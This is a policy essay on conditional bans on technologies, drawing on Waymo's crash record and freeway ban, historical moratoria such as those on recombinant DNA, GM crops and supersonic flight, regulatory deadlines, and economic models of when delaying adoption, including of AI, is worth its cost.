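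Britain settled the main questions in one statute, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Under the Act, ministers' safety principles must say that self-driving vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Each authorised vehicle must have one company responsible for how it drives, and the person in the driving seat is not liable for the car's driving while the system is in control. The Act also makes it a crime for a company to withhold or falsify safety information, the failing for which Cruise lost its Californian permits.

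California's law requires the DMV to be satisfied that a car is safe, without specifying how safe. Britain has had to wait because its Automated Vehicles Act depends on detailed regulations that the government expects to finish only in the second half of 2027. In 2025 ministers brought forward small pilots of taxis and buses without a safety driver to spring 2026. Taxi-like services also need the consent of the local licensing authority, which gives British cities a say within the national scheme. Boston and Washington are using separate laws instead.

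### Waymo's crash record

The best evidence about how driverless cars perform comes from Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by June 2026. Waymo calculates that they had 82 percent fewer crashes causing injury than average human drivers would have had on the same kinds of street, or about 180 instead of just over 1,000. It also calculates that they had 95 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death.

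| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Injury crashes per million miles, human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |

These are the company's own calculations, but they use public crash reports that other researchers can check. Waymo raises the figures for human drivers because people fail to report about 32 percent of injury crashes to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74 percent. Deaths are so rare that data from 271 million miles alone can't show much about them.

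The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent group funded by American car insurers, found a similar pattern in older data. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counted only crashes from 2021 to 2024 that a person would normally report to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81 percent fewer that caused injuries. Their crash rate was only 35 percent lower in San Francisco, and it was 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The overall Waymo estimate is based on 64 crashes. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) adds that robotaxis often drive empty, which lowers their injury figures because fewer people are aboard to get hurt.

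None of this shows that California's permits made the cars safer. Waymo's crash rate was lower in Phoenix and Austin than in either Californian area, although Arizona and Texas required much less of it for most of those years. The comparison is crude because traffic differs between the cities, and Waymo might have improved its software everywhere to satisfy California.

### The freeway ban

Waymo's safety figures cover only surface streets. Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles on November 12, 2025, according to *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (Insurance Journal, 2025). It paused them in May 2026 because its cars kept driving into closed roadworks. It reported more than a dozen such cases to federal regulators in a recall, and resumed the rides later that year.

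Despite the fix, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame on November 5. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it. On November 11 the DMV barred the company's driverless cars from California's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", as Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo said the Highway 101 incident caused no injuries or collisions, and it suspended driverless freeway rides in its other markets too. Its cars still carry passengers on ordinary streets.

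A longer wait before deployment would probably not have found this problem, unless it had included a lot of freeway driving. The DMV caught it because the cars were on the road, and it could add a condition to one permit without cancelling the service. Its April 2026 rules explicitly allow limits on location, speed, weather and fleet size, whereas in 2023 it suspended Cruise outright.

To end the restriction, Waymo has to prove that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The DMV has not given a timeline or said how reliable the cars must be. But Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, so it can collect this evidence during the restriction.

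## How long do conditional bans last, and what ends them?

Conditional bans have lasted from a few months to more than half a century, measured until an ordinary applicant could get permission.

| What the ban covered | Start | Exit condition | End or present state | Years | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two kinds of recombinant DNA experiment, worldwide | July 1974 | Hazards evaluated, or a way found to contain them | Ended February 1975 | 0.6 | A vote at a scheduled conference |
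| Recombinant DNA work, Cambridge, Massachusetts | July 1976 | A council decision after a local review | Ended February 1977 | 0.6 | The residents' report and an ordinance |
| Trials using retroviruses in blood stem cells, US | January 2003 | FDA satisfied about leukaemia, trial by trial | Most restarted | Under 1 | Researchers found the cause |
| Funding for some influenza, SARS and MERS experiments, US | October 2014 | A new federal review policy | Ended December 2017 | 3.2 | The policy |
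| Cars without a driver, California | September 2014 | State rules | Ended April 2018 | 3.5 | The rules |
| New genetically modified crops, European Union | October 1998 | None in law; some governments wanted labelling rules | Ended May 2004, for food | 5.6 | Labelling rules, under pressure from a trade complaint |
| Paid drone flights within the pilot's sight, US | February 2007 | A federal rule | Ended August 2016 | 9.5 | The rule |
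| Heavy trucks without a driver, California | September 2014 | State rules | Ended April 2026 | 11.6 | The rules |
| High-volume fracking, New York | July 2008 | A state environmental review | Became a permanent ban, December 2014 | 6.4 | The review went against it |
| Pregnancies from edited embryos, US | December 2015 | None | Renewed every year | 11 so far | – |
| New nuclear plants, California | June 1976 | A proven way to dispose of the waste | Condition unmet | 50 so far | – |
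| Civil supersonic flight over land, US | 1973 | None | Repeal proposed in 2026 | 53 so far | – |

Half of these bans ended within six years. The eight that ended in permission lasted a little over four years on average, but that average understates how long these bans last because it leaves out the ones still running.

These twelve cases are not a random sample either. Bans become well known when they last a long time or somebody sues, so nobody writes a history of most short, uneventful waits for a licence. Other bans are so effective that they deter the companies that would have complained about them. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas makes a similar point about technologies that governments and firms chose not to build. People remember the weapons that spread and pay little attention to the abandoned designs. Maas mentions English investors who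 ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. The twelve cases can show how bans end, but not how long a typical one lasts.

### Five bans in other fields

After October 1998, applications for genetically modified crops stopped reaching a final decision in the European Union, although it never announced a halt. In June 1999 five governments, led by France and Denmark, declared that they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling the products and tracing them through the food chain. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization in 2003. Its panel reported in 2006 that the EU had run a de facto moratorium, causing "undue delay", which trade law forbids, and that 24 of the 27 individual applications it examined had been unduly delayed. It did not rule on whether the crops were safe.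 By then the EU had adopted its labelling rules and, in May 2004, approved a sweetcorn for food, so the complaint may have hastened the moratorium's end, but the ruling came too late to cause it. Farmers waited longer than food importers, as the EU approved no new crop for cultivation until a starch potato in 2010. This suggests that labelling was not the only objection.

California's 1976 law forbids new nuclear plants until the state's energy commission finds that there is a demonstrated, federally approved way to dispose of high-level waste. The condition is fairly clear, but neither the state nor a utility can meet it. A 1982 federal law promised that the government would start collecting spent fuel in 1998. Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the site for a permanent repository, the Obama administration abandoned it, and none has opened for the country's spent fuel. Utilities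 challenged the California law, but the Supreme Court upheld it in 1983, accepting that the state's concern was the cost of reactors with nowhere to send their waste. The law may have stopped few plants. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, from the research group AI Impacts, argues that federal regulation made new reactors uneconomic everywhere in the United States. From 1979 through 2012, no American utility started building a reactor that it later finished.

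In 1973 the FAA banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound (above Mach 1) over the United States without special authorization, because their shock waves merge into a loud boom on the ground. Researchers could not then identify a level of boom that people would accept, according to the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), so the agency limited speed instead of noise. It noted at the time that aircraft might one day fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground, but it set no test for this and no date for reviewing the ban. Between 1986 and 1994 it considered new take-off and landing noise rules for supersonic aircraft, which would have left the overland ban in place, then dropped them for lack of research. The special authorizations cover only research and testing, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains, so no airline could use them to open a route.

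In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the supersonic ban and to take the necessary steps within six months, according to FlightGlobal's *Executive order instructs US FAA to repeal ‘outdated’ overland supersonic ban*. The agency's proposal, published about a year later, would replace the speed limit with a limit on the boom of 0.11 pounds per square foot at the surface, compared with roughly 2 for Concorde. Operators would have to show by measurement or modelling that they could stay below the limit, but would then not need permission for each flight. The FAA estimates that dropping the special authorizations would save only about $2.4 million in paperwork, presumably because so few companies apply for them. Comments closed on August 17, 2026, and the order calls for final noise standards by June 2027. Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland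 Flight* (2026) warns that further rules on take-off and landing noise may have to follow. The House of Representatives has passed a bill that would give the FAA a year to lift the ban, according to AVweb's *House Moves to Bring Back Civil Overland Supersonic Flight*. A Senate committee has approved its own version, according to the business-aviation association NBAA.

In 2008 New York began an environmental review of high-volume hydraulic fracturing and issued no permits during it. In December 2014 the state's health commissioner advised that the health risks were too uncertain, and Governor Andrew Cuomo's administration announced a ban, which legislators later wrote into the budget law for fiscal year 2021. That law also put a moratorium on fracking with gelled propane until the state published a study of its effects. As of November 2025, the state had not started the study and had no deadline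 for it, according to Fry (2025) in *New York fracking spends a decade in regulatory limbo*. Fry writes for the Pacific Legal Foundation, which was looking for landowners willing to sue, and calls the sequence a deliberate strategy. That is hard to prove, but it is consistent with the state's decision in December 2024 to ban fracking with carbon dioxide after a Texas company proposed it.

The US government has twice stopped paying for experiments that might make dangerous germs worse. The first pause, in October 2014, covered work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or better at spreading through the air between mammals. It stopped 21 projects, and NIH later let ten of them continue. Officials assigned the review to a contractor, which assessed the risks and benefits, and an advisory board, which reported in May 2016. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health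 department adopted a procedure for reviewing such projects before funding them. The second pause began with an executive order in May 2025. It covered a much wider range of germs and gave the White House science office 120 days to write a new policy, but the September deadline passed without one. Privately funded work remained legal during both pauses.

### How often agencies meet their deadlines

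Congress tries to shorten waits like these by setting deadlines for agencies, as it did for drones. *Deadlines in administrative law* (Gersen and O'Connell, 2008), one of the first large studies of whether this works, found that deadlines make agencies act faster, though only modestly. Congress set most of them for a handful of agencies and tended to reserve them for the more important rules. Agencies with a deadline were also more likely to issue a rule first and take comments afterwards.

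Federal agencies met only 47.4 percent of the 2,684 congressional deadlines examined in *Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines* (Atherley, 2015), a paper for the free-market R Street Institute. The paper covered deadlines from 1995 to 2014 for which agencies had recorded both a due date and an outcome. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) met 64.5 percent of its deadlines, but the Transportation Department, which includes the FAA, met only about 40 percent. Between 2009 and 2012, when Congress was setting its drone deadlines, the Transportation Department met 29 percent.

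Smaller counts vary widely. Atherley cites one by the American Action Forum, a conservative think tank, which found that agencies had missed 47 percent of the deadlines in the 2010 health-insurance law. Public Citizen looked at 159 rules with deadlines in 2011 and found that agencies had missed 78 percent of them.

These figures are rough. They come from the agencies' own entries in a government list of planned rules, and Atherley had to discard more than a third of the deadlines in it because the entries were incomplete or unsuitable. A rule issued one day late counts as a missed deadline, as does one that was never issued. If a conditional ban depends on a rule that is never issued, the ban never ends. Yackee and Yackee (2016) found that many laws authorising an agency to regulate produce no binding rule, and that agencies are more likely to act when Congress requires them to regulate than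 when it only allows them to.

Bertelli and Doherty (2019), in *Setting the Regulatory Agenda*, treat missed deadlines as a management problem, in which an agency has too few staff to write all its rules and must also judge which ones are politically possible. *A Race for the Regs* uses laws from 1995 to 2014 to show that legislators add to this workload by imposing more rulemaking deadlines when one party controls both Congress and the presidency, apparently to secure their policies before they lose power.

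Agencies are much more likely to meet deadlines set by a court. They met nearly 80 percent of just under 600 such deadlines in Atherley's data, and the EPA met almost 90 percent. In 1993 a union and Public Citizen asked OSHA, the workplace safety agency, to limit exposure to hexavalent chromium, a toxic compound used in dyes and coatings. They sued over the delay in 1997 and lost. A second suit succeeded in 2002 and led to an agreed timetable, with a proposal due by October 2004 and a final rule by February 2006. OSHA had done very little for almost ten years, but it met both dates.

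The gap between the two rates probably overstates the power of judges. Most court deadlines in the data concern endangered species and pollution, where agencies and campaigners have been suing and settling for decades, and agencies that help negotiate a date tend to choose one they can meet. Getting to court is also difficult. Judges weigh several factors when deciding whether a delay is unreasonable, and often nobody can show enough harm to sue. *Compelling Compliance* (Sylvester, 2024) cites the 2005 law setting federal standards for driving licences used as identification. The first compliance date was in 2008, but the government kept postponing enforcement, eventually to May 2025.

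Deadlines can make regulators' work worse. Porat's *Deadlines and Comprehensive Regulations* reviews research showing that the White House spends less time checking rules with deadlines, and that the EPA's economic analyses were better when it had longer to write them. In one study Porat describes, deadlines for reviewing new drugs made the FDA faster but also more likely to approve drugs it should have rejected.

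### The first device of its kind

Some of the wait for a new technology comes from being first. Ariel Stern, then at Harvard Business School, measured this for high-risk medical devices, which need FDA approval before sale. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) found that the first device of each kind spent about 7.2 months (34 percent) longer in review than the second. Earlier studies had found that being first was an advantage for drugs. Stern's explanation for the difference, reported in FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices*, is that drugs are a fairly uniform category that the agency has regulated for decades, while devices vary enormously, so the agency often has to work out what to ask for.

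Stern found little evidence that new devices take longer because their science is harder to assess, since approval times were largely unrelated to how technologically novel a device was. Published instructions made much more difference. *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*, from the Smith School of Business, reports that after the FDA issued guidance on what evidence applicants should provide for nine types of device, later approvals took about 40 percent less time, or 6.1 months less. Part of that gain may be due to timing, because the FDA is likely to write guidance once it already understands a type of device. But the result fits what happened with drones, where the FAA cleared its backlog only after it began approving petitions that resembled earlier ones.

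Stern also found that small firms were less likely to be first, which makes sense if they can't afford an extra seven months without sales. That delay is still much shorter than the waits for drones or trucks. A device maker can apply on the first day, and the FDA has to work out its standards while reviewing a real product. Under a conditional ban that ends only with a rule, the regulator has to finish the standards before it can consider any application.

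### Why some bans end and others don't

All eight bans that ended in permission did so after someone had met the stated condition, at least on paper. This is limited support for conditional bans, because for drones, cars, trucks and virus research the condition was only that officials finish writing a document. Meeting it is better evidence of when they finished than of whether the technology had become safe.

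The shortest bans could be ended by people who were ready to end them. The biologists who called for the 1974 pause also organised the meeting that ended it, and the Cambridge council had its residents' report within months. California, by contrast, wrote the condition in its nuclear law but depends on Congress and several federal agencies to satisfy it. They have not built a repository for reasons that California's ban does not affect, chiefly Nevada's opposition.

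A conditional ban is also easier to end if people can check whether its condition has been met. The FDA could reopen gene-therapy trials in 2003 because researchers had found where the virus was inserting itself. The FAA had no comparable way to judge sonic booms until it chose a numerical standard. But someone also has to do the checking. New York could learn a good deal about gelled propane by commissioning the study that its law requires.

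Whether officials do the work needed to lift a conditional ban depends a lot on who gains from delay. The Teamsters wanted California's trucks to keep their drivers, and opponents of fracking in New York had no reason to want a second study. New York halted fracking before drilling began, so it had none of the entrenched local industry that Wansley feared, only landowners who hoped to lease their land.

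The supersonic ban lasted for decades partly because hardly anybody was trying to end it. Congress had cancelled funding for an American supersonic airliner in 1971, and Concorde, which was British and French, could make money over the Atlantic. Then Boom Supersonic, a Colorado company, set out to sell a new airliner. In January 2025 it flew a test aircraft faster than sound and reported that no boom had reached the ground. The aircraft flew at an altitude and speed at which the shock waves bend back upwards. Engineers had understood this method in principle since the 1970s, but the FAA had lacked a company with an airliner to sell and a president who wanted to help it.

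When an agency has no reason of its own to hurry, someone else has to be able to force a decision. Statutory deadlines are weak tools for this, as the drone industry found. Presidential orders have worked better, though not punctually. Trump's order on long-distance drone flights was soon followed by a proposal, but the White House's own science office missed the deadline in the order on virus research. Treaty deadlines may also fail. The one Nauru triggered in 2021 expired before the International Seabed Authority had finished its rules for seabed mining.

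Courts can usually order an agency to decide but can't tell it what to decide. Gersen and O'Connell note that a new deadline is essentially the only remedy a judge can offer. For example, the American company Pioneer asked the EU in 2001 for permission to sell a type of maize for cultivation. In 2013 an EU court ruled that the European Commission had unlawfully failed to act on the request. The Commission then put the maize to a vote of the member governments, and 19 opposed it. That wasn't enough to reject it under the voting rules, so the Commission could have approved the crop, but it didn't.

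## Does waiting make a technology safer?

Whether a conditional ban makes anyone safer depends on what people do during the wait. They may study the hazard, write rules and train inspectors, or build protections elsewhere in society.

Researchers can sometimes study a hazard before anyone is exposed to it. NIH virologists tested one of the main fears about recombinant DNA by feeding mice bacteria that carried viral DNA, while strict rules still blocked most such work. Other hazards appear only with use. The halts in gene therapy led researchers to find hundreds of unreported adverse events and the cause of the French leukaemias, but only because doctors had already treated patients.

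Officials can write rules and train inspectors with little more than a few test machines, though they have less evidence to work from. Protective measures often don't need the technology at all. For example, a government can stockpile vaccines before it allows riskier virus research. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) suggests a digital library of historical records with time stamps that nobody can alter, so that people can later recognise AI forgeries. But a ban doesn't make anyone do this work. California made new nuclear plants conditional on a waste repository 50 years ago, and no one has built the repository.

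### When a delay is worth its cost

Suppose a technology would bring a benefit of B a year, and a regulator holds it back for T years. There is a probability p that it will cause a loss of L, and the wait removes a share r of that expected harm. The delay is worth its cost if

p × L × r > B × T

Waiting is worthwhile only if the expected harm it prevents is greater than the benefit people give up. Suppose a technology would bring benefits of 10 a year and has a 10% chance of causing a loss of 1,000, so the expected harm is 100. A two-year wait gives up 20 in benefits, so it has to remove more than a fifth of the expected harm. A five-year wait would have to remove more than half. A ten-year wait would give up as much as the entire expected harm, so it couldn't come out ahead even if it made the technology perfectly safe.

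The threshold rises if developers leave. Suppose half the activity moves abroad, the home country still loses the full benefit, and the harm would be global, as with an escaped virus. The wait now affects only the half that stayed, which has an expected harm of 50, and must remove more than 40 percent of that harm (r > 0.4) to be worthwhile. If 80 percent or more of the activity moves, no two-year wait is worthwhile. A local harm, such as a drone falling on someone, is different because the danger moves abroad with the activity.

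At the FAA's lowest estimate of the net benefit of small drones, a two-year wait costs about $300 million. The Transportation Department at the time valued preventing one death at a little under $10 million, so the wait would have had to prevent about 30 deaths to be worth it. The true number is lower, because exemptions recovered some of the benefit after 2014 and the market was smaller before that. It is still hard to believe that the wait prevented close to that many, since hundreds of thousands of hobbyists could already fly the same machines.

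If the loss L is a million instead of a thousand, a two-year wait is worthwhile once r exceeds 0.0002, and the yearly benefit hardly matters. Supporters of pausing a potentially catastrophic technology rely on this reasoning. The dispute is then over whether waiting reduces the risk at all, since waiting could also increase it, for example by letting the least careful developers get ahead. It is also easy to assume a huge loss that nobody can check.

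The share r is usually the hardest of these numbers to estimate. Economists have mostly approached it by studying how people find out whether a technology is harmful.

### Learning before an irreversible step

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop wild land when the consequences are uncertain and the damage can't be undone. They showed that the prospect of learning more gives an extra reason to wait, and they called this added value of waiting quasi-option value.

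Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, restate the argument with two periods. Suppose that developing the land brings a benefit of 20 in the first period. In the second, it brings 200 with probability 0.9 or a loss of 1,000 with probability 0.1. Developing in the first period is worth 20 + 180 − 100 = 100 on average. Waiting to learn the outcome, and developing only if it is good, is worth 180. A planner who ignores the information that will arrive would value waiting at 180 − 100 = 80, and so would develop in the first period. The quasi-option value is 100, the difference between the two valuations of waiting.

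This is the delay condition with r = 1, because the news settles the question completely. The expected harm is 100 and the wait costs 20, so waiting is better by 80. As the OECD explains, the argument for waiting requires an opportunity to learn as well as uncertainty and irreversibility. If nobody learns anything, waiting only costs 20. Arrow and Fisher also accepted that an irreversible step can be the right one.

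In their model, information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning, and contrast it with dependent learning, where people can find out only by going ahead. An oil company has to drill exploratory wells to learn whether a structure off California holds enough oil to sell, but biologists can study a forest's medicinal plants without anyone clearing the trees. Fisher and Hanemann thought that learning about environmental harm was usually independent. When learning is dependent, they add, the amount of development needed matters, since a few wells may answer the question.

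### Models of slower and faster adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply similar reasoning to a technology, such as generative AI, that could spread through the whole economy. In their model, the technology may eventually cause a disaster, after which some industries that have adopted it can't switch back. The damage grows with the technology's productivity. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that the technology is safe, so the best course is to adopt it slowly at first and then faster, starting where it could do the least damage.

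In their numerical example, there is a 20 percent chance that a disaster will ever happen, and if it does, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the industries using the technology can't abandon it, and the damage is one to five times an industry's output. Under these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the technology improves by 3.8 percent a year instead of 2.6, full adoption should take almost 60 years, because a more productive technology does more damage when it goes wrong and a short delay matters less when the benefits will keep growing for decades.

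Acemoglu and Lensman assume that news of the danger arrives at the same rate however many industries use the technology. They chose this partly for simplicity and partly because people can recognise many misuses before a technology spreads widely. Under their formula, 20 years without a disaster would lower the estimated risk from 20 percent to about 8, but two years would lower it only to about 18. A two-year halt would reveal roughly a tenth of the disasters to come (r of about 0.1), half of what the worked example above requires. The assumptions that support decades of gradual adoption therefore give little support to a short, complete halt. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest banning the technology until a set date only in the industries where it could do the most harm, and letting the others decide whether to use it.

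Gans assumes the opposite, that people discover harm only by using the technology and are more likely to notice it the more they use it. Suppose that full use brings a benefit of 1 per period, that a harmful technology does damage of 5 per period, and that the next period counts 0.9 as much as this one. A planner who can't learn from use should adopt the technology only if the chance of harm is below 20 percent. A planner who can try it and then withdraw it should adopt it even if the chance is as high as about 32 percent, because if it proves harmful in the first period, the planner can withdraw it before the next.

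In Gans's model, if nobody can withdraw the technology, the prospect of learning can either lower or raise early adoption. A planner who puts the chance of harm at 15 percent should adopt fully if there is no prospect of learning, but start at about three quarters of full use if there is. A planner who puts it at 21 percent should stay out if there is no prospect of learning, but start at a little under half of full use if there is. The table shows how the prospect of learning changes early adoption.

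| | People learn only through use | People learn as time passes |
|---|---|---|
| People can withdraw the technology | Adopt faster | No change |
| They can't, and expect it to do more good than harm | Adopt more slowly | Adopt more slowly |
| They can't, and expect it to do more harm than good | Adopt faster, unless the odds are very poor | No change |

Gans thinks laboratory testing works for medicines and building materials but less well when people change their behaviour in response to a technology. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's work, lists misinformation, disrupted schooling and lost jobs as harms that are hard to assess before AI is in real use. Gans also finds that protective measures can partly replace learning through use, because people who can limit the damage afterwards have less need to discover it early.

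In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model learning both from use and from the passage of time. A company decides how far to scale up a technology and can't scale it back. The company knows at least as much as the regulator, but gains more than society does if the technology succeeds, or bears less of the harm if it fails. They prove that a regulator who doesn't know what the company knows, or how much it stands to gain, gets the best guaranteed result by capping scale and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. The company may stay below the cap, and because it is more willing than society to take the risk, society benefits whenever it does. The regulator would have no reason to abandon the cap later.

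Their argument still holds if people also develop protective measures over time, provided that harm gets no easier to fix as the technology spreads. It doesn't account for companies that move abroad or regulators who are slow to adjust the cap.

A conditional ban allows no use of a technology until an agency publishes a document. Starting with no use can be right, particularly if researchers can study the hazard without users. If they can't, the ban prevents them from collecting the evidence that would justify allowing some use.

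These economists agree that learning is useful only if it can still change a decision, and that caution is more important when a step is irreversible. They disagree about how much people must use a technology to learn about it, and the answer varies by technology. With embryo editing, laboratories can count cuts in the wrong place, but people can learn how edited children develop only after some are born, and by then the edits can't be removed.

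### Driverless cars, early or late

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) presents the best-known model of the harm from delaying driverless cars. It compares allowing sales once the cars are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer.

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a RAND report, Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios for the introduction of autonomous cars and found none in which waiting saved lives over the long term. At best the number of deaths was about the same. RAND's shorter *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the scenarios. In one, cars that are 10 percent safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020, are 90 percent safer by 2035, and account for 80 percent of miles driven after 40 years. They save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In the other,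 regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Buyers then adopt them faster, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

Users of Kalra and Groves's model supply the figures for how fast self-driving cars will spread and improve, so the model does not predict either. The result depends heavily on the assumption that the cars improve faster when they drive more. Waiting would do as well as early deployment only if the cars improved quickly without widespread use, which Kalra and Groves considered implausible.

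Waymo has since come close to doing this. Its cars had about 80 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 271 million driverless miles, a tiny share of the more than three trillion miles Americans drive each year. The company operates only in selected cities and hasn't matched human drivers everywhere, as its trouble with freeway roadworks shows, but it seems to have learned a great deal from a relatively small, closely watched fleet. This weakens the case for selling millions of cars that are only slightly safer than people, but it doesn't support keeping all driverless cars off the road, because Waymo needed those miles to learn.

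The comparison also starts from cars that are already known to be safer than people, so it shows the harm of waiting for better ones. A regulator deciding on a new car doesn't know whether it is 10 percent safer or 10 percent more dangerous, and RAND acknowledged that there was no accepted way to measure this before widespread use. Kalra added that one crash could cause a backlash that stopped the industry, and thought the right threshold probably lay between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse had co-founded Nuro, the delivery-robot company, and said this had not influenced the report.

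### The dispute over the drug lag

In 1962 Congress began requiring drug companies to prove that new medicines were effective as well as safe. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published the first major estimate of the law's cost. American companies had introduced an average of 42 medicines with new active ingredients a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. According to the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, where Peltzman taught, the study compared what consumers gained from the removal of ineffective drugs with what they lost because effective ones never reached the market. Peltzman concluded that the losses were much larger, and that the law cost consumers about as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on medicines.

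The FDA and others argued that the decline came from a shortage of promising discoveries. Supporters of Peltzman's conclusion replied that innovation had fallen much less in the rest of the world, although other governments were tightening their rules too. A general shortage of ideas is therefore unlikely to explain the whole American decline, but the comparison doesn't show how many of the missing drugs would have worked. Peltzman judged that partly from whether doctors kept buying a drug as they gained experience with it. This is a weak test because many patients recover anyway and doctors can easily credit the medicine.

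The study is also weaker evidence about safety than people often assume. Congress acted after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects, mostly abroad. The FDA had kept the drug off the American market under existing safety law. The 1962 amendments required proof of effectiveness and made FDA approval compulsory, and comparing the years before and after can't separate the effects of the two changes.

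In 2008 Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that a law under which drug companies pay fees for faster FDA reviews had brought society a net gain of $14 billion to $31 billion. Critics objected that the estimate understated the harm from drugs that companies later withdrew, such as Vioxx, a painkiller that caused heart attacks.

In *Peltzman Revisited*, Mulligan (2022) concluded that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits, partly because it changed the course of the whole economy. Mulligan also notes that people waiting for an approved treatment often turn to products outside the FDA's control, which may be unsafe or useless. The delay condition should include this among the harms of waiting.

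These studies are better evidence of what people lose from a delay than of the harm it prevents. Drug approval also differs from the bans on drones and driverless trucks because companies can test a medicine on a limited number of patients while the public waits. If a trial shows that the drug is dangerous, the wait has prevented harm in the way Arrow and Fisher described.

### Do technologies jump ahead after a pause?

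A pause could make things worse if the technology advanced suddenly afterward, leaving people less time to adapt than if it had improved steadily. This could happen if the technology's components kept improving during the pause. AI researchers call this effect hardware overhang, because developers could come out of a ban with much more powerful chips to train on.

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) reports a search through several hundred graphs for cases where a technology progressed steadily, paused because of an outside cause, and then grew rapidly back to its old trend. The graphs came from a database with 135 entries, mostly on the cost and output of technologies, and from 21 case studies of technical records. The only partial match was the land speed record. Nobody broke it between 1939 and 1947, and significant progress resumed only in 1963,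 when drivers began using the jet engines that aircraft makers had developed in the meantime. The record then rose very quickly for two years, but it didn't quite reach the old trend and soon stalled again.

Optical cables did catch up with their earlier trend, but the pause was technical, because engineers had to make three improvements at once before moving to the next generation. Americans drank less after Prohibition, the national ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933, than before it. The discussion of *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* on the forum LessWrong included another possible case, the US navy between the world wars. But a navy's size depends mainly on how much a government wants to spend, and the other great powers' navies did not follow the same pattern.

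AI Impacts offers three explanations for the shortage of examples. Governments often extend temporary bans or replace them with permanent restrictions. Investors and skilled workers leave a field they expect to stay closed. Suppliers have less reason to improve a component if a major customer has stopped buying it. The last explanation applies to AI, which accounts for much of the demand for advanced chips, but hardly to racing cars, which account for almost none of the demand for jet engines.

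The search is decent evidence that catch-up is uncommon, though weaker than the number of graphs suggests. Few of those technologies had been through a ban that a government later lifted completely, and the graphs mostly track cost, output and records, which might not show a sudden rise in danger.

Commercial drones were well placed to catch up once the restrictions eased, because manufacturers could keep improving the drones they sold to hobbyists. By 2016 a business could buy a far better drone than the foam wing Pirker flew in 2011. The improvement didn't surprise regulators, because hobbyists had already been flying the new models in public.

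## Where do developers and users go when no licence is available?

People who can't get a licence can wait, carry on without one, or move to a place that allows the activity. Their choice depends mostly on how easily they can hide or move the activity, how much they would lose by leaving the closed market, and whether their home country can punish them for what they do abroad.

Operating without a licence is profitable when the gain is larger than the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. The drone pilot Raphael Pirker settled for $1,100. For a wedding photographer with a one-in-a-thousand risk of the same outcome on each flight, the expected penalty would be about a dollar per flight. Robotaxis are much harder to hide, and California stopped Uber's within a week of their launch. He Jiankui could hide edited embryos in ordinary fertility treatment because they look like any others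 under a microscope.

Moving is cheap when the activity needs only a few people and portable equipment. Uber could move its cars to Arizona, and drone companies tested abroad with small teams. Companies that want to drill for New York's shale gas have to do it in New York. A firm that moves also gives up its home customers unless it can sell to them from abroad, so when the home market is large, firms tend to move only their testing and keep lobbying at home.

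Governments usually can't prosecute conduct that is legal where it happens, but they may control something else the person needs, such as funding. NIH could cut Martin Cline's grants over treatments he gave abroad, but John Zhang ran a private clinic and got only a warning from the FDA.

### When a large market exports its rules

Firms can move away from a regulator, but most of their customers stay where they are. If a market is too big to give up and a separate version for it would cost too much, a firm follows the strictest rules everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect, after the European Union's influence on companies elsewhere.

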